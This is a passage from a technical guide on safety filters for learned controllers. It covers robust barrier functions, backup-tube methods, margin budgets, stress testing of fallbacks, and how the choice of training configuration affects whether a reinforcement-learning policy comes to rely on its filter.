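Their first example shows why an ordinary barrier function is not enough. A single variable x must stay at or below 2, and it changes at the rate −x + x²u. With the command u = 0, x decays towards zero from any positive start, so doing nothing is safe. With a constant disturbance of 1 added to the command, x grows without limit in about 0.7 units of time if it starts at 2, but still decays to zero if it starts at 0.9. Here again, whether a trusted controller can keep the system safe depends on where it takes over.

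Their remedy adds a term to the safety condition. Write the rate of change of h as F + Gu, where G measures how strongly the command moves h. An ordinary barrier filter requires F + Gu ≥ −λh for some rate λ. The robust version requires

F + Gu ≥ −λh + κG²,

with κ set by the designer. A disturbance of size D in the command can lower the left side by at most |G|D. Completing the square shows that κG² − |G|D is never less than −D²/(4κ), so h cannot fall below −D²/(4κλ). A larger κ gives a smaller overshoot. In the example, with κ and λ both equal to 1, a disturbance of 1 can carry x no further than 2.25. The bound is a loose one, since at x = 2 the new controller pushes x back for any constant disturbance below 4.5.

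This suits limits that a system can cross briefly without harm, such as a temperature or a speed. If no overshoot is allowed, as with a wall, the designer can move the limit inwards by the size of the overshoot, but must then know D in advance. The theory also covers only disturbances that enter through the command. If h has a lowest possible value, the definition stops applying once the disturbance is large enough for γ(D) to reach the magnitude of that value. Even without this limit on the disturbance, Kolathaya and Ames point out that a large disturbance can take the state far into the unsafe region.

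### When the actuators cannot supply the robustness

The extra term κG² demands effort, and the actuators may not have it. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, give the exact condition. Let M be the largest value that Gu can take within the actuators' limits. Some permitted command satisfies the robust condition if and only if

κ ≤ (F + λh + M)/G²,

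provided the numerator is positive. If it is negative, even the ordinary barrier condition is out of reach, and no choice of κ helps.

The cart's nominal envelope, h = d − v²/(2a), is computed for full braking. At the edge h is zero and full braking only just keeps it from falling, so F + λh + M is also zero and there is no braking left for a robustness term. When an envelope already uses the fallback's full strength, changing the filter's formula alone cannot make it robust, and the designer has to shrink the envelope first. If the designer computes the cart's envelope for braking at 4 m/s² and the brakes can deliver 5, the numerator at the edge becomes v/4 and κ can be as large as 4/v, or 0.4 at 10 m/s.

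Li and colleagues let the robustness term weaken as the system moves away from the edge, which avoids needless caution there. In their motivating simulation, the command may not exceed 15 in either direction, but at the strictest of the five settings they tried, the robustness term alone would require a command of about 55 at the edge. They choose the settings offline by solving a linear programme over sampled states, with a guarantee that also covers the states between the samples. The safety result still assumes a known bound on the disturbance.

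### Simulating the fallback with room for error

A filter that checks recoverability by simulation needs its allowance around the simulated path instead. The simulation assumes no disturbance, while the real system could follow any path nearby. In *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024) surround the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain every path that a disturbance of size at most ξ could produce. The filter accepts a state only if the whole tube stays admissible and its far end lies inside a backup set, where the fallback can hold the system indefinitely.

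The tube widens with time. For a smooth system, the gap between the simulated path and the real one after τ seconds is at most

(ξ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1),

where L measures how quickly neighbouring paths can separate under the fallback.

This general bound can be larger than necessary. For the cart, where L is 1, a push of at most 0.5 m/s² gives a bound of 3.2 after two seconds of braking, in a measure that combines metres with metres per second. The push can actually move the cart at most 1 metre and change its speed by at most 1 m/s, a combined gap of 1.4. Where a bound specific to the system exists, van Wijk and colleagues recommend using it. If the fallback draws neighbouring paths together, the tube settles at a nearly constant width instead of growing exponentially.

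An example much like the cart, with braking of at most 1 and a disturbance of 0.08, shows the drawback of the general bound. Lengthening the simulation from 0.5 seconds at first enlarged the set of accepted states, because the fallback had more time to reach the backup set. Past a certain length, the set of accepted states would shrink again, because the tube would become too wide by the end of the simulation to fit inside the backup set.

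The simulation also tests its path only at separate instants, Δ seconds apart. To cover the moments in between, the filter requires extra clearance of

(Δ/2) × H × (S + ξ),

where H is the most that h can change per unit of state and S is the fastest that the state can change under the fallback. For a cart that never exceeds 10 m/s, this comes to 0.58 metres with Δ = 0.1 and 0.12 metres with Δ = 0.02. Finer steps in the simulation are an inexpensive way to recover margin if the computer can keep up.

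The method requires a known bound ξ on the disturbance and a fallback that keeps the system in the backup set under every disturbance within that bound. The filter's optimiser may still fail to find an acceptable command. If it does, the filter applies the fallback until an acceptable command exists again, and safety still holds.

In a spacecraft simulation, the craft must not rotate faster than 1 rad/s, and an unknown disturbance changes its rotation rate by up to 0.1 rad/s each second. The ordinary backup filter makes no allowance for the disturbance, which amounts to using the robust filter with ξ = 0, and it let the craft exceed the limit several times. With ξ set to the disturbance's true bound, the robust filter kept the craft within the limit throughout.

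If the worst disturbance is large but rare, always planning for it wastes margin. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes estimating the disturbance while the system runs and widening the tube only for the error in the estimate. The designer then needs a bound on that error, and sudden gusts make this difficult because the estimate takes time to catch up.

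### Tightening the constraints of a plan

The same problem arises in predictive filters, which use a plan instead of a fixed fallback. Schoellig and colleagues explain that these filters account for uncertainty by tightening the constraints on the plan.

For the cart, a push of 0.5 m/s² moves it 0.25 metres off its planned position after one second and 1 metre after two. A plan must therefore keep 0.25 metres clear of the wall one second ahead and 1 metre clear two seconds ahead. As each planned moment gets nearer, it needs less clearance, and the reduction is just enough to absorb the disturbance that has occurred meanwhile. If the designer also suitably tightens the set of safe states in which each plan must end, the filter can always turn an acceptable plan into a new acceptable plan at the next step.

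This again assumes that the disturbance stays within a stated bound. A larger one can leave the filter with no acceptable plan. Designers commonly prepare for that by letting the plan violate a constraint at a steep penalty. Schoellig and colleagues note that, for convex problems, a large enough linear penalty leaves the answer unchanged whenever the original constraints can be met. The filter then violates a constraint only when no plan can meet them all, and in that case it returns a plan with a small violation instead of no plan. This is sensible in an emergency, but it does not guarantee safety.

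### What sampling costs

Barrier conditions describe continuous motion, while the computer updates its command only every Δt seconds. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, bound the resulting error for their method, which trains a policy behind a barrier filter so that it can later run without one. They start from a command that would keep h from falling faster than αh in continuous time, and show that after k updates

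h ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h₀ − μ/(αΔt),

where h₀ is the starting value and μ is the largest error that one update can make by treating h as a straight line. The proof adds up these errors, each of which fades by a factor of 1 − αΔt at every later update. As Δt goes to zero, the last term vanishes.

Suppose a robot must stay inside a circular pen of radius 5 metres, with h = 25 − r², where r is its distance from the centre. It moves at up to 2 m/s, and α is 1 per second. Each step is straight but the fence is curved, so a step along the fence takes the robot slightly outside. Under the bound, the robot can be at most 5.04 metres from the centre with ten updates a second, and 5.004 metres with a hundred. This error would be zero if the fence were straight.

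The theorem assumes that the robot reaches any commanded velocity instantly, so the robot has no stopping distance. It also assumes that the robot stays within a bounded region, and it guarantees safety only at update times.

More importantly for a margin budget, the theorem does not account for disturbance, though the same summation can include it. If a drift of 0.1 m/s pushes the robot outwards, the accumulated effect lets it settle about 10 centimetres beyond the fence. More frequent updates reduce the margin needed for sampling but not the margin needed for this drift.

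### Getting the disturbance bound from data

All of these methods need a bound on the disturbance, and for many systems nobody can write one down. When a robot arm slides a fried egg onto a plate, the result depends on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot's camera can't measure. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) estimates the bound from recorded runs with a method called LUCID.

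Their filter works inside a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts a probability distribution over the latent state that follows an action. LUCID lets an opponent replace this distribution with a worse one, as long as the replacement stays within a set statistical distance of the original and rarely produces latent states unlike any in the training data. Without the second limit, the opponent could choose physically impossible outcomes and make every action look dangerous.

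Conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, sets the size of each limit. For the distance limit it works as follows:

1. Record runs that the model did not train on.
2. At every step of each run, measure how far the model's prediction was from what actually happened, and keep the largest value for that run.
3. Choose a threshold that all but a fraction α of the runs stay below, with a small correction for the number of runs.

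A new run then stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least 1 − α. Using the largest value from each run matters because successive steps are not independent. Seo and Bajcsy used 1,000 runs and α = 0.01 for each limit in their first experiment. The two error rates add up to 2%, so at least 98% of new runs should stay within both limits. The filter then approximately solves the recoverability game by training one network to keep the system safe and another to play the opponent.

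That experiment used a simulated car whose true recoverable set the researchers could compute. A hidden fault randomly reversed the steering in one version, and the car drifted by up to 0.3 m/s in each direction in the other. The researchers ran 1,000 random driving sequences with each filter, half of which would have ended in failure under the worst disturbance.

| Filter | Failures, reversed steering | Failures, drift |
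|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome only | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten sampled outcomes | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| LUCID | 3.8% | 2.1% |

With drift, LUCID classed 6.6% of the truly unsafe states as safe, compared with 33.7% for the filter that used only the expected outcome. On a real robot arm, it reduced failures from 44% to 13%. These are large improvements, but the remaining errors show that calibrating the disturbance set does not make the filter exact. The calibration covers only the model's prediction errors, but the filter also depends on two trained networks and a learned failure detector.

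The guarantee on prediction errors assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded runs, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A learned controller can break this assumption even if the weather and hardware stay the same. Recorded runs of random or cautious driving will rarely show the car at high speed near an obstacle, but a controller that maximises reward may spend most of its time in that situation. The threshold then reflects the model's errors in conditions that the controller rarely encounters. To keep the threshold relevant, engineers need to record new runs with the current controller driving and recalibrate.

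## Measuring how close the controller runs and testing the fallback from there

The margin budget gives the distance the fallback needs. The distance it will actually have depends on where the learned controller takes the system, so engineers have to measure it. They can then test the fallback from the states in which it will take over. Both steps use the policy that will go into service, with learning turned off.

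### Recording the margin

Engineers run the frozen policy behind its filter and log the state, the margin, the proposed action and the executed action at every control step. They should compute the margin from the true state. A simulator supplies this directly, but a test vehicle needs an independent instrument to measure it. If they use the cart's range sensor instead and it reads 0.2 metres too far, every logged margin will be 0.2 metres too large.

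The average margin is a poor guide to how close the controller runs to the edge. On the 40-metre trip, the cart in a hurry has an average margin of 13.3 metres, although it has no margin for the second half of the trip. The smallest margin in each run, the 1st and 5th percentiles, and the share of time below the required margin are more useful. Engineers should leave out time spent parked because it would distort the percentiles and the share of time.

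The required margin changes with speed. For the cart with all three faults, it is 2.31 metres at 10 m/s and 1.2 metres at 6 m/s, so engineers have to compare the actual and required margins at each time step. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a simpler, common technique, which shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. At 10 m/s and ten checks a second, the cart moves 1 metre per step, less than half of the required 2.31 metres. The technique allows for movement between checks but not for weak brakes or a sensor error.

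Some studies report time to collision instead of margin. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives its minimum over each run. Time to collision is easy to compute, but it can't replace the margin. A cart 6 metres from the wall at 5 m/s and a cart 24 metres away at 20 m/s are both 1.2 seconds from a collision. The slower cart can stop with 3.5 metres to spare, but the faster one needs 40 metres to stop and is already certain to crash.

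Engineers can compute the intervention rate from the same log. With a switching filter, they should count takeovers, meaning unbroken stretches during which the fallback drives, and record how long each one lasts. A count alone understates how much a filter intervenes when its takeovers are long. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, one version of a robot's filter had a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, which kept the fallback in charge for an extended period.

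The size of a correction is the difference between the proposed and the executed action. With a projection filter, this shows how far the proposal was from a safe action, but with a switching filter it mostly reflects how strongly the fallback acts. When the cart's controller proposed coasting with half a metre of margin, the switching filter braked at 5 m/s², although about 2.5 m/s² would have been enough. Engineers can calculate the smallest sufficient correction from the log and report it for either kind of filter.

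### Running the same policy with the filter off

Next, engineers rerun the frozen policy with the filter disabled, using the same starting states and disturbances. The monitor should keep logging the interventions it would have made. A simulator suits this test because a policy that relies on its filter may crash immediately.

The intervention rate can't show whether a policy relies on its filter, because a filter may also block harmless actions. Miller and colleagues give an example with three states, one of which is unsafe. The untrusted controller alternates between the two safe states forever. The fallback can hold the system in the first state but would take it from the second into the unsafe one, so only the first is recoverable. A switching filter built on the recoverable set therefore rejects the untrusted controller at every step, even though the controller would never cause a violation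 without the filter.

Margin and reliance can occur in any combination, as four versions of the cart show.

| | Safe with the filter off | Unsafe with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with little margin | Travels at 10 m/s and brakes fully at exactly 10 metres | Holds full throttle until a filter built on the nominal model brakes at the last moment |
| Keeps ample margin | Inspects the track at 2 m/s and stops 5 metres short of the wall | Never brakes, but its filter keeps the margin above 5 metres |

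On the nominal model with the filter on, none of the four carts hits the wall. An engineer who looked only at interventions would approve the cart that brakes at exactly 10 metres, but it crashes as soon as its brakes weaken, so it needs a larger enforced margin. The cart that never brakes would be approved on margin alone, even though it crashes as soon as its filter stops working. It needs either a more dependable filter or a policy that can stop by itself.

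### Starting the fallback where the controller hands over

The recovery test begins with the states at which the fallback took over in the logged runs. Engineers save everything that affects the next few seconds, including the last command sent to the brakes but not yet received. If a policy runs at the edge without triggering the filter, the log contains no takeovers, so engineers should force one in each of the states with the least margin.

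Testers start the fallback from every saved state and add disturbances, first up to the design bound and then beyond it. As in an implicit check, a run counts as a recovery only if it violates no constraint and ends in a state where the fallback can hold the system indefinitely.

The cart shows the kind of results such a test might give. It hands over to the fallback at 10 m/s when the sensor reads 12.31 metres, the limit in the margin budget. The delay and the range error are both present. The design bound for lost braking is 0.5 m/s². The last column shows the same test from a more typical state, at the same speed but with the sensor reading 30 metres.

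| Braking lost (share of design bound) | From the handover state | From 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops 1.1 m short | Stops 18.8 m short |
| 100% | Stops at the wall | Stops 17.7 m short |
| 120% | Hits at 1.5 m/s | Stops 17.4 m short |
| 200% | Hits at 3.3 m/s | Stops 16.3 m short |
| 300% | Hits at 4.7 m/s | Stops 14.5 m short |

A failure inside the design bound means the filter or the budget contains an error. Failures beyond the bound are expected, but engineers should still report how quickly they become frequent and how severe they are. A fallback with no reserve where it is needed would still pass the test from 30 metres.

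Testing from random starting states is misleading in the same way. Suppose engineers draw states evenly from the nominal recoverable set, with distances up to 40 metres and speeds up to 14 m/s, and test the fallback with braking of 4.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The fallback recovers from about 96% of them. But a learned controller that runs at the nominal edge hands over only in states from the other 4%, where the fallback always fails.

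Miller and colleagues' results include a discrepancy of this kind in a cruise-control task, where one vehicle follows another at a safe distance. A switch based on reachability analysis, which computes all the states the system could reach, had no failures in 100 scenarios with randomised parameters. Yet it violated the safety limit in one of three variations that the researchers had set up by hand. The failure rate over the random scenarios did not reveal the starting condition that led to this violation.

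Random disturbances can be as misleading as random states because they tend to cancel out. A push that takes a new random value every tenth of a second, up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, typically moves the cart's stopping point by about 15 centimetres. A constant push towards the wall moves it by 1.11 metres. Engineers therefore need to search for harmful sequences of disturbances.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) does this with a second reinforcement learner, which searches in simulation for the most likely path to a failure. Engineers can use it without knowing how the tested system works inside. Lee applied it to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely near mid-air collisions. An extended version searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, so it would suit comparing an old fallback with its replacement. To test a fallback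 in a runtime-assurance system, engineers could start the search from the saved handover states.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound applies to each failure separately, so a thousand different failures with a probability of one in a million each still add up to one in a thousand. It also requires the search to have found the most likely failure, and a reinforcement learner may stop at a less likely one.

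Engineers can then use the results to set the margin at which the filter intervenes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends calibrating switching thresholds by testing, but classes the result as empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. Engineers also have to repeat the test after moving the threshold, because a controller that runs at the edge of the envelope will then hand over control in different states.

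### From failures per takeover to failures per hour

A recovery test measures how often the fallback fails once it has taken over. The failure rate in service also depends on how often it has to:

failures per hour = takeovers per hour × probability that a takeover fails.

| Takeovers | Failures per takeover | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 hours |
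| 10 per hour | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 10 per hour | 1 in 100 | 10 hours |

The first two rows describe the same fallback with the same test results. Replacing a controller that rarely needs the fallback with one that needs it ten times an hour makes failures 10,000 times as frequent. In the third row, the new controller also hands over closer to the edge, so each takeover is more likely to fail, and the two increases multiply. A failure rate measured on the old controller's takeovers is then too low for the new one.

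Frequent takeovers also make a safety claim harder to support by testing. If 3,000 independent takeovers produce no failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 1 in 1,000 per takeover. That is enough to support a claim of one failure per million hours if the fallback takes over once every 1,000 hours. At ten takeovers an hour, the same claim requires a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, and so about 30 million takeovers without a failure. Few projects can run that many realistic tests.

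The formula counts only failures of the fallback. A cart that brakes by itself at exactly 10 metres has no takeovers, so the formula gives zero, but the cart still crashes if its brakes are weak. For a controller that runs at the edge of the envelope, engineers should also estimate how often a fault or disturbance is likely to occur while the margin is too small to absorb it.

### How an optimiser selects the filter's errors

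A filter's model is too cautious in some places and too optimistic in others. Where it is too optimistic, the filter lets the controller go faster or closer than is safe. If this brings more reward, an optimiser will favour those places, so the model's average error understates its error where the controller operates.

A hypothetical depot has ten lanes, each ending at a wall. A cart can brake at 5 m/s² in every lane, but engineers have measured this once per lane, with a typical error of 0.3 m/s². Their filter and training simulator use the measured values. The measurements are correct on average, so if a controller chose a lane at random, the average error in its chosen lane would be zero. But a controller trained for speed chooses the lane with the highest measured value, because the filter allows the latest braking there. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of ten measurements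 is too high by 0.46 m/s² on average. At 10 m/s, a filter with that error lets the cart get within 9.16 metres of the wall before braking, and the cart hits it at 2.9 m/s. With a hundred lanes, the average error in the chosen lane is about 0.75 m/s².

This can happen even if the learner has no information about the filter's errors. It only has to benefit from them in training without crashing, which is the case here because the simulator contains the same errors as the filter. If the simulator used the true braking in each lane, the cart would crash in training and the learner could learn that the lane is dangerous.

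Engineers should therefore measure model error in the states that the trained policy visits, especially those where it hands over to the fallback. A filter can also adjust to errors that it observes in service. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a learned filter that adjusts its switching rule by comparing its past safety predictions with what happened. The filter estimates a range of possible safety values for the proposed action and switches to the fallback if the range suggests that the action might be unsafe. In simulations of a car and of a Safety Gymnasium task, it led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. Its safety guarantee is soft, and it must make some prediction errors before it can adjust to them.

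### The racing car and other experiments

*On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tests a switching filter on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, the filter computes a set of boxes that contains every position the car could reach in the next second if it held its current steering command. If any box touches a wall or a traffic cone, a fallback that steers towards gaps between obstacles takes over. The learned controller regains control only after its proposals have looked safe for 25 consecutive checks, or 1.25 seconds.

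The researchers compared four learned controllers. Two imitated a conventional driving program, one using camera images and the other laser range readings. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for progress round the track, one using SAC and the other augmented random search, which tunes a simple linear policy. All four learned on a track without cones, assuming a steady 1 m/s, and the two reinforcement learners trained without the fallback. The table gives the share of time each controller kept control in simulation with six randomly placed cones.

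| Learned controller | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, camera | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| Imitation, laser | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning, SAC | 43% | 13% | 9% |
| Reinforcement learning, random search | 67% | 46% | 27% |

The SAC controller lost control to the fallback most often at every speed. Musau and colleagues attribute this to its training for fast laps, which made it aggressive in turns. The laser-based imitator used the same network design, so the difference probably comes from how the two learned. This fits the expectation that rewarding speed leads to more takeovers, although these figures measure time in control, not safety margin.

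The 1,440 simulated runs ended in 93 collisions. Each run lasted at most a minute, so this is about one collision for every quarter of an hour of driving. Of the 93 collisions, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the imitation controllers, so the reward-trained controllers did not cause most of them. The researchers chose the one-second look-ahead from the real car's stopping times, but friction in the simulator was quite different. Lengthening the look-ahead eliminated these 53 collisions.

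The cart example helps explain why speed mattered. A filter that looks one second ahead, assuming constant speed, switches to the fallback 10 metres from the wall when the cart is moving at 10 m/s, which is exactly its braking distance. At 15 m/s the filter switches at 15 metres, but the cart needs 22.5 metres to stop. The look-ahead time needed grows in proportion to speed, and it grows further if the brakes are weaker than expected.

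A longer look-ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the filter still predicts only what the learned controller's command would do and never checks whether the fallback could recover. Miller and colleagues show that such a filter can let the system enter a state from which every path leads to a violation, and that a longer path only delays the violation. Musau and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility for their car. They also hadn't verified the fallback, so the collision count doesn't distinguish collisions caused by late handovers from those caused by the fallback's bad driving. Restarting the fallback from the recorded handover states would separate the two causes.

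On the real car, 80 runs produced no collisions, but the track had no cones and the car never went faster than 1 m/s, which weakens this evidence. The learned controllers drove only about 9 to 26% of the time on average, depending on the controller and the settings. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so the filter predicted a collision almost constantly, and the runs mainly tested the fallback at low speed.

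*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, which pairs a reinforcement learner with a fallback that avoids any velocity leading to a collision. The researchers proved the design correct and report that it stayed safe in simulated lane changes in dense traffic, even when the learned policy would have left the safe states.

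Musau and colleagues do not report how close their car came to the edge of its recoverable set, and studies that do report closeness may measure it to the constraint itself, as Miller and colleagues do with time to collision. Their untrusted controllers were hand-written, but they trained the switch with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every step in which the untrusted controller was active. In a task where one vehicle follows another along a curve, the learned switch kept the untrusted controller active for 48 to 53% of the time, compared with 20 to 36% for the reachability-based switch. The minimum time to collision was shorter, at 86 to 104 milliseconds instead of 153 to 179. In an aircraft task, however, the learned switch increased both the untrusted controller's share of the time and the minimum time to collision. More use of the untrusted controller therefore doesn't always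 shorten the minimum time to collision, and an approver needs to see both figures.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking* also reports how close a robot came to its constraint, a limit of 0.9 metres on deviation from its path. The filter kept the largest deviation below this limit, as planned. But sharp turns in the track produced worst cases that the reachability analysis had not covered, so the analysis did not guarantee that the robot would stay within the limit on those turns.

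## Choosing how the filter takes part in training

Tests on a finished policy can show that it relies on its filter, but fixing this may then require retraining. Before training, the designer decides whether to include the filter and what the learner records when the filter intervenes. These choices partly determine whether the policy comes to rely on the filter.

### Six training configurations

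In the earlier example, the cart is 10.5 metres from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and the learner proposes to coast for the next tenth of a second. The table shows what the learner records for this step in each configuration. Where an action has to be replaced, a switching filter replaces it.

| Configuration | What the learner stores | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Coast; the reward; 9.5 m at 10 m/s | Coasting here leads to a crash, after enough crashes to connect the two |
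| No filter, penalty for violations | The same, with a penalty on the later step in which the cart hits the wall | The same, with a cost for the crash that the designer has chosen |
| Filter as an unseen part of the environment | Coast; the reward; 9.53 m at 9.5 m/s | Coasting here slows the cart |
| Filter with a penalty for each intervention | Coast; the reward minus the penalty; 9.53 m at 9.5 m/s | Coasting here slows the cart and costs something |
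| Executed action recorded | Brake at 5 m/s²; the reward; 9.53 m at 9.5 m/s | What full braking does here, but nothing about coasting |
| Blocked actions masked out | A permitted action; its reward; its result | Which permitted action is best, but nothing about coasting |

Hamilton and colleagues write the first five of these as data records. SAC stores the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. PPO also stores an estimate of the state's value and the policy's log-probability for the action. The log-probability matters when the recorded action is not the one the policy chose.

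Without a filter, the reward has to make crashing score worse than driving safely, which is easy to get wrong. If the cart's reward is minus the trip time and the episode ends at the wall, full throttle from 40 metres ends it after 4 seconds, while the quickest safe trip takes 5.66 seconds. Crashing is then the best policy unless the penalty for it exceeds 1.66 seconds. To address a similar problem in their pendulum task, Hamilton and colleagues added a constant to the reward, so that most steps earned a positive reward and ending an episode early brought no benefit.

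### Why blocked proposals tie

The filter is now part of the environment, but the learner receives no information about it. To keep the numbers small, the reward is the cart's speed after one step. The filter is a projection filter, which in this state replaces coasting with braking at about 2.5 m/s².

| Proposed braking (m/s²) | Executed (m/s²) | Margin afterwards (m) | Reward | With a fixed penalty of 0.1 | With a penalty of 0.04 × (correction)² |
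|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (full throttle) | 2.5 | 0 | 9.75 | 9.65 | 7.50 |
| 0 (coasting) | 2.5 | 0 | 9.75 | 9.65 | 9.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 9.75 | 9.65 | 9.71 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 9.60 | 9.60 | 9.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

In the fourth column, the first four proposals earn the same reward because the filter turns them all into the same action. A learner that proposes coasting gets no sign that braking at 2.5 m/s² would be better, and braking would not increase its reward.

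Exploration noise makes this worse. Suppose the learner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² to its braking. If its proposals centre on 2.5 m/s², half of them brake harder than necessary and the average reward falls to 9.73. If they centre on coasting, the filter corrects nearly all of them to 2.5 m/s² and the average stays at 9.75. The noisy learner therefore receives slightly more reward by proposing actions well inside the unsafe range, which gives it an incentive to rely on the filter.

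*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this many-to-one mapping "action aliasing". It affects learning through the critic, a network that many algorithms train to predict the return that follows an action. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher predicted returns. The paper proves that an accurate critic predicts the same return for all the unsafe actions that project to the same safe one, so it doesn't push the policy back towards the safe set.

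When the action has several dimensions, only part of the information disappears. If a robot drives diagonally into a wall, the critic can still show whether moving faster along the wall would help, but not whether pushing less hard into it would. In a corner, where two constraints are active, changing the action in either direction may not change the critic's value.

Flatness can also reduce performance. Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a quadrotor whose best action was a safe one. After 50 updates, the policy still proposed unsafe actions whose projections were not the best safe action. A less accurate critic can work better here, because its errors may create a slope where the true values are flat.

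### What an intervention penalty changes

A penalty breaks the tie, making 2.5 m/s² the best proposal in both penalty columns of the table. That proposal passes the check, but only just, and the margin afterwards is still zero.

The same holds for any policy that relies on its filter. Replacing each of its proposals with the action the filter would have executed gives a new policy that moves the system along the same path and earns the same task reward, but incurs no penalty. So if the learner can represent this new policy and acts without noise, the penalty changes what the best policy proposes but not the path it follows. In the cart example, the penalty replaces a controller that holds full throttle until the filter brakes with one that brakes fully itself at exactly 10 metres. The new controller leaves no more margin for weak brakes than the old one.

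With the fixed penalty of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² raises the best average proposal from 2.5 to 2.76 m/s², because it can trigger the filter by accident and incur the penalty. That leaves about 5 centimetres of margin after the step, whereas the margin budget for this cart requires 2.31 metres at 10 m/s. The margin shrinks to about 3 centimetres with noise of 0.1 m/s² and disappears without noise.

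A penalty that grows with the size of the correction is easier to learn from than a fixed one. A fixed penalty is the same for every blocked proposal, so a learner that starts by coasting sees no benefit until it happens to try a permitted action. The growing penalty shrinks as proposals get closer to a permitted action, so the learner can improve gradually from anywhere in the blocked range. Markgraf and colleagues describe the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions as a common choice.

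Designers also have to set the penalty's size relative to the task reward. In the spacecraft docking tasks of Hamilton and colleagues, the penalty was 0.001 for each step with an intervention, and an episode lasted at most 1,000 steps. A policy that triggered the filter at every step would lose at most 1 in total, the same amount it gained by docking successfully. In their pendulum task, an intervention subtracted 1 from a reward of at most 5 per step.

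### Recording the executed action

The designer can record the action the filter applied instead of penalising the proposal. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this matches each reward to the action that produced it. They expect it to suit off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones, which assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy.

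For PPO, the mismatch can be large. Suppose the policy's proposals centre on coasting with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The recorded action is then ten standard deviations from the policy's mean. Before PPO's limits on each update apply, it shifts that mean about ten times as much as an ordinary sample would. The update moves the policy towards braking if the step went better than expected and away from braking if it went worse.

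Off-policy learners have a subtler problem. In the table, a critic that sees only executed actions learns that braking at 5 m/s² earns 9.50, at 4 earns 9.60 and at 2.5 earns 9.75. A straight line through these points predicts 10.0 for coasting and 10.5 for full throttle. The learner then proposes full throttle, but the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead, and the learner records the braking. It never stores a result for full throttle, so it never corrects the prediction.

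In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) consider projecting actions onto a safe set in Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest predicted return (or, in their paper, the lowest predicted cost). They warn that predictions can't be trusted outside the safe set, because the learner has no data there, and that the action predicted to be best may lie outside it. Projecting that action onto the safe set does not generally give the best safe action.

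Suppose a robot's critic gives a value of 10 to driving straight ahead, 7 to steering 15 degrees left and 4 to steering 10 degrees right, but an obstacle blocks the way ahead. Projection picks the right turn because it is the nearest safe heading, although the left turn has a higher value. Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the best action among the safe ones instead. The learner must apply the same restriction when it estimates the value of the next state, or the untrustworthy predictions for unsafe actions will enter its training targets.

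Krasowski and colleagues also describe storing two records for each intervention, one with the proposed action and a penalty and the other with the executed action, so that the learner has data on both sides of the limit. The Neural Simplex Architecture adds an estimate of what the blocked action would have led to.

### Masking blocked actions in advance

A mask removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With a finite list of actions, it sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one:

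π_mask(a | s) = π(a | s) / (sum of π over the safe actions) for each safe action a.

Suppose the cart's policy assigns 50% probability to full throttle, 30% to coasting, 15% to braking at 2.5 m/s² and 5% to braking at 5 m/s². Only the two braking actions are safe in this state, so the mask raises their probabilities to 75% and 25%. Every recorded action is then both proposed and executed, which removes the tie and the mismatch between proposed and executed actions.

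The policy can still come to rely on the mask, because the masked probabilities don't depend on the scores the network gives to the blocked actions. Training on this state therefore doesn't lower those scores, though updates from other states may change them. Without the mask, this policy would choose an unsafe action 80% of the time. A designer who uses masking should plan to keep the mask in service.

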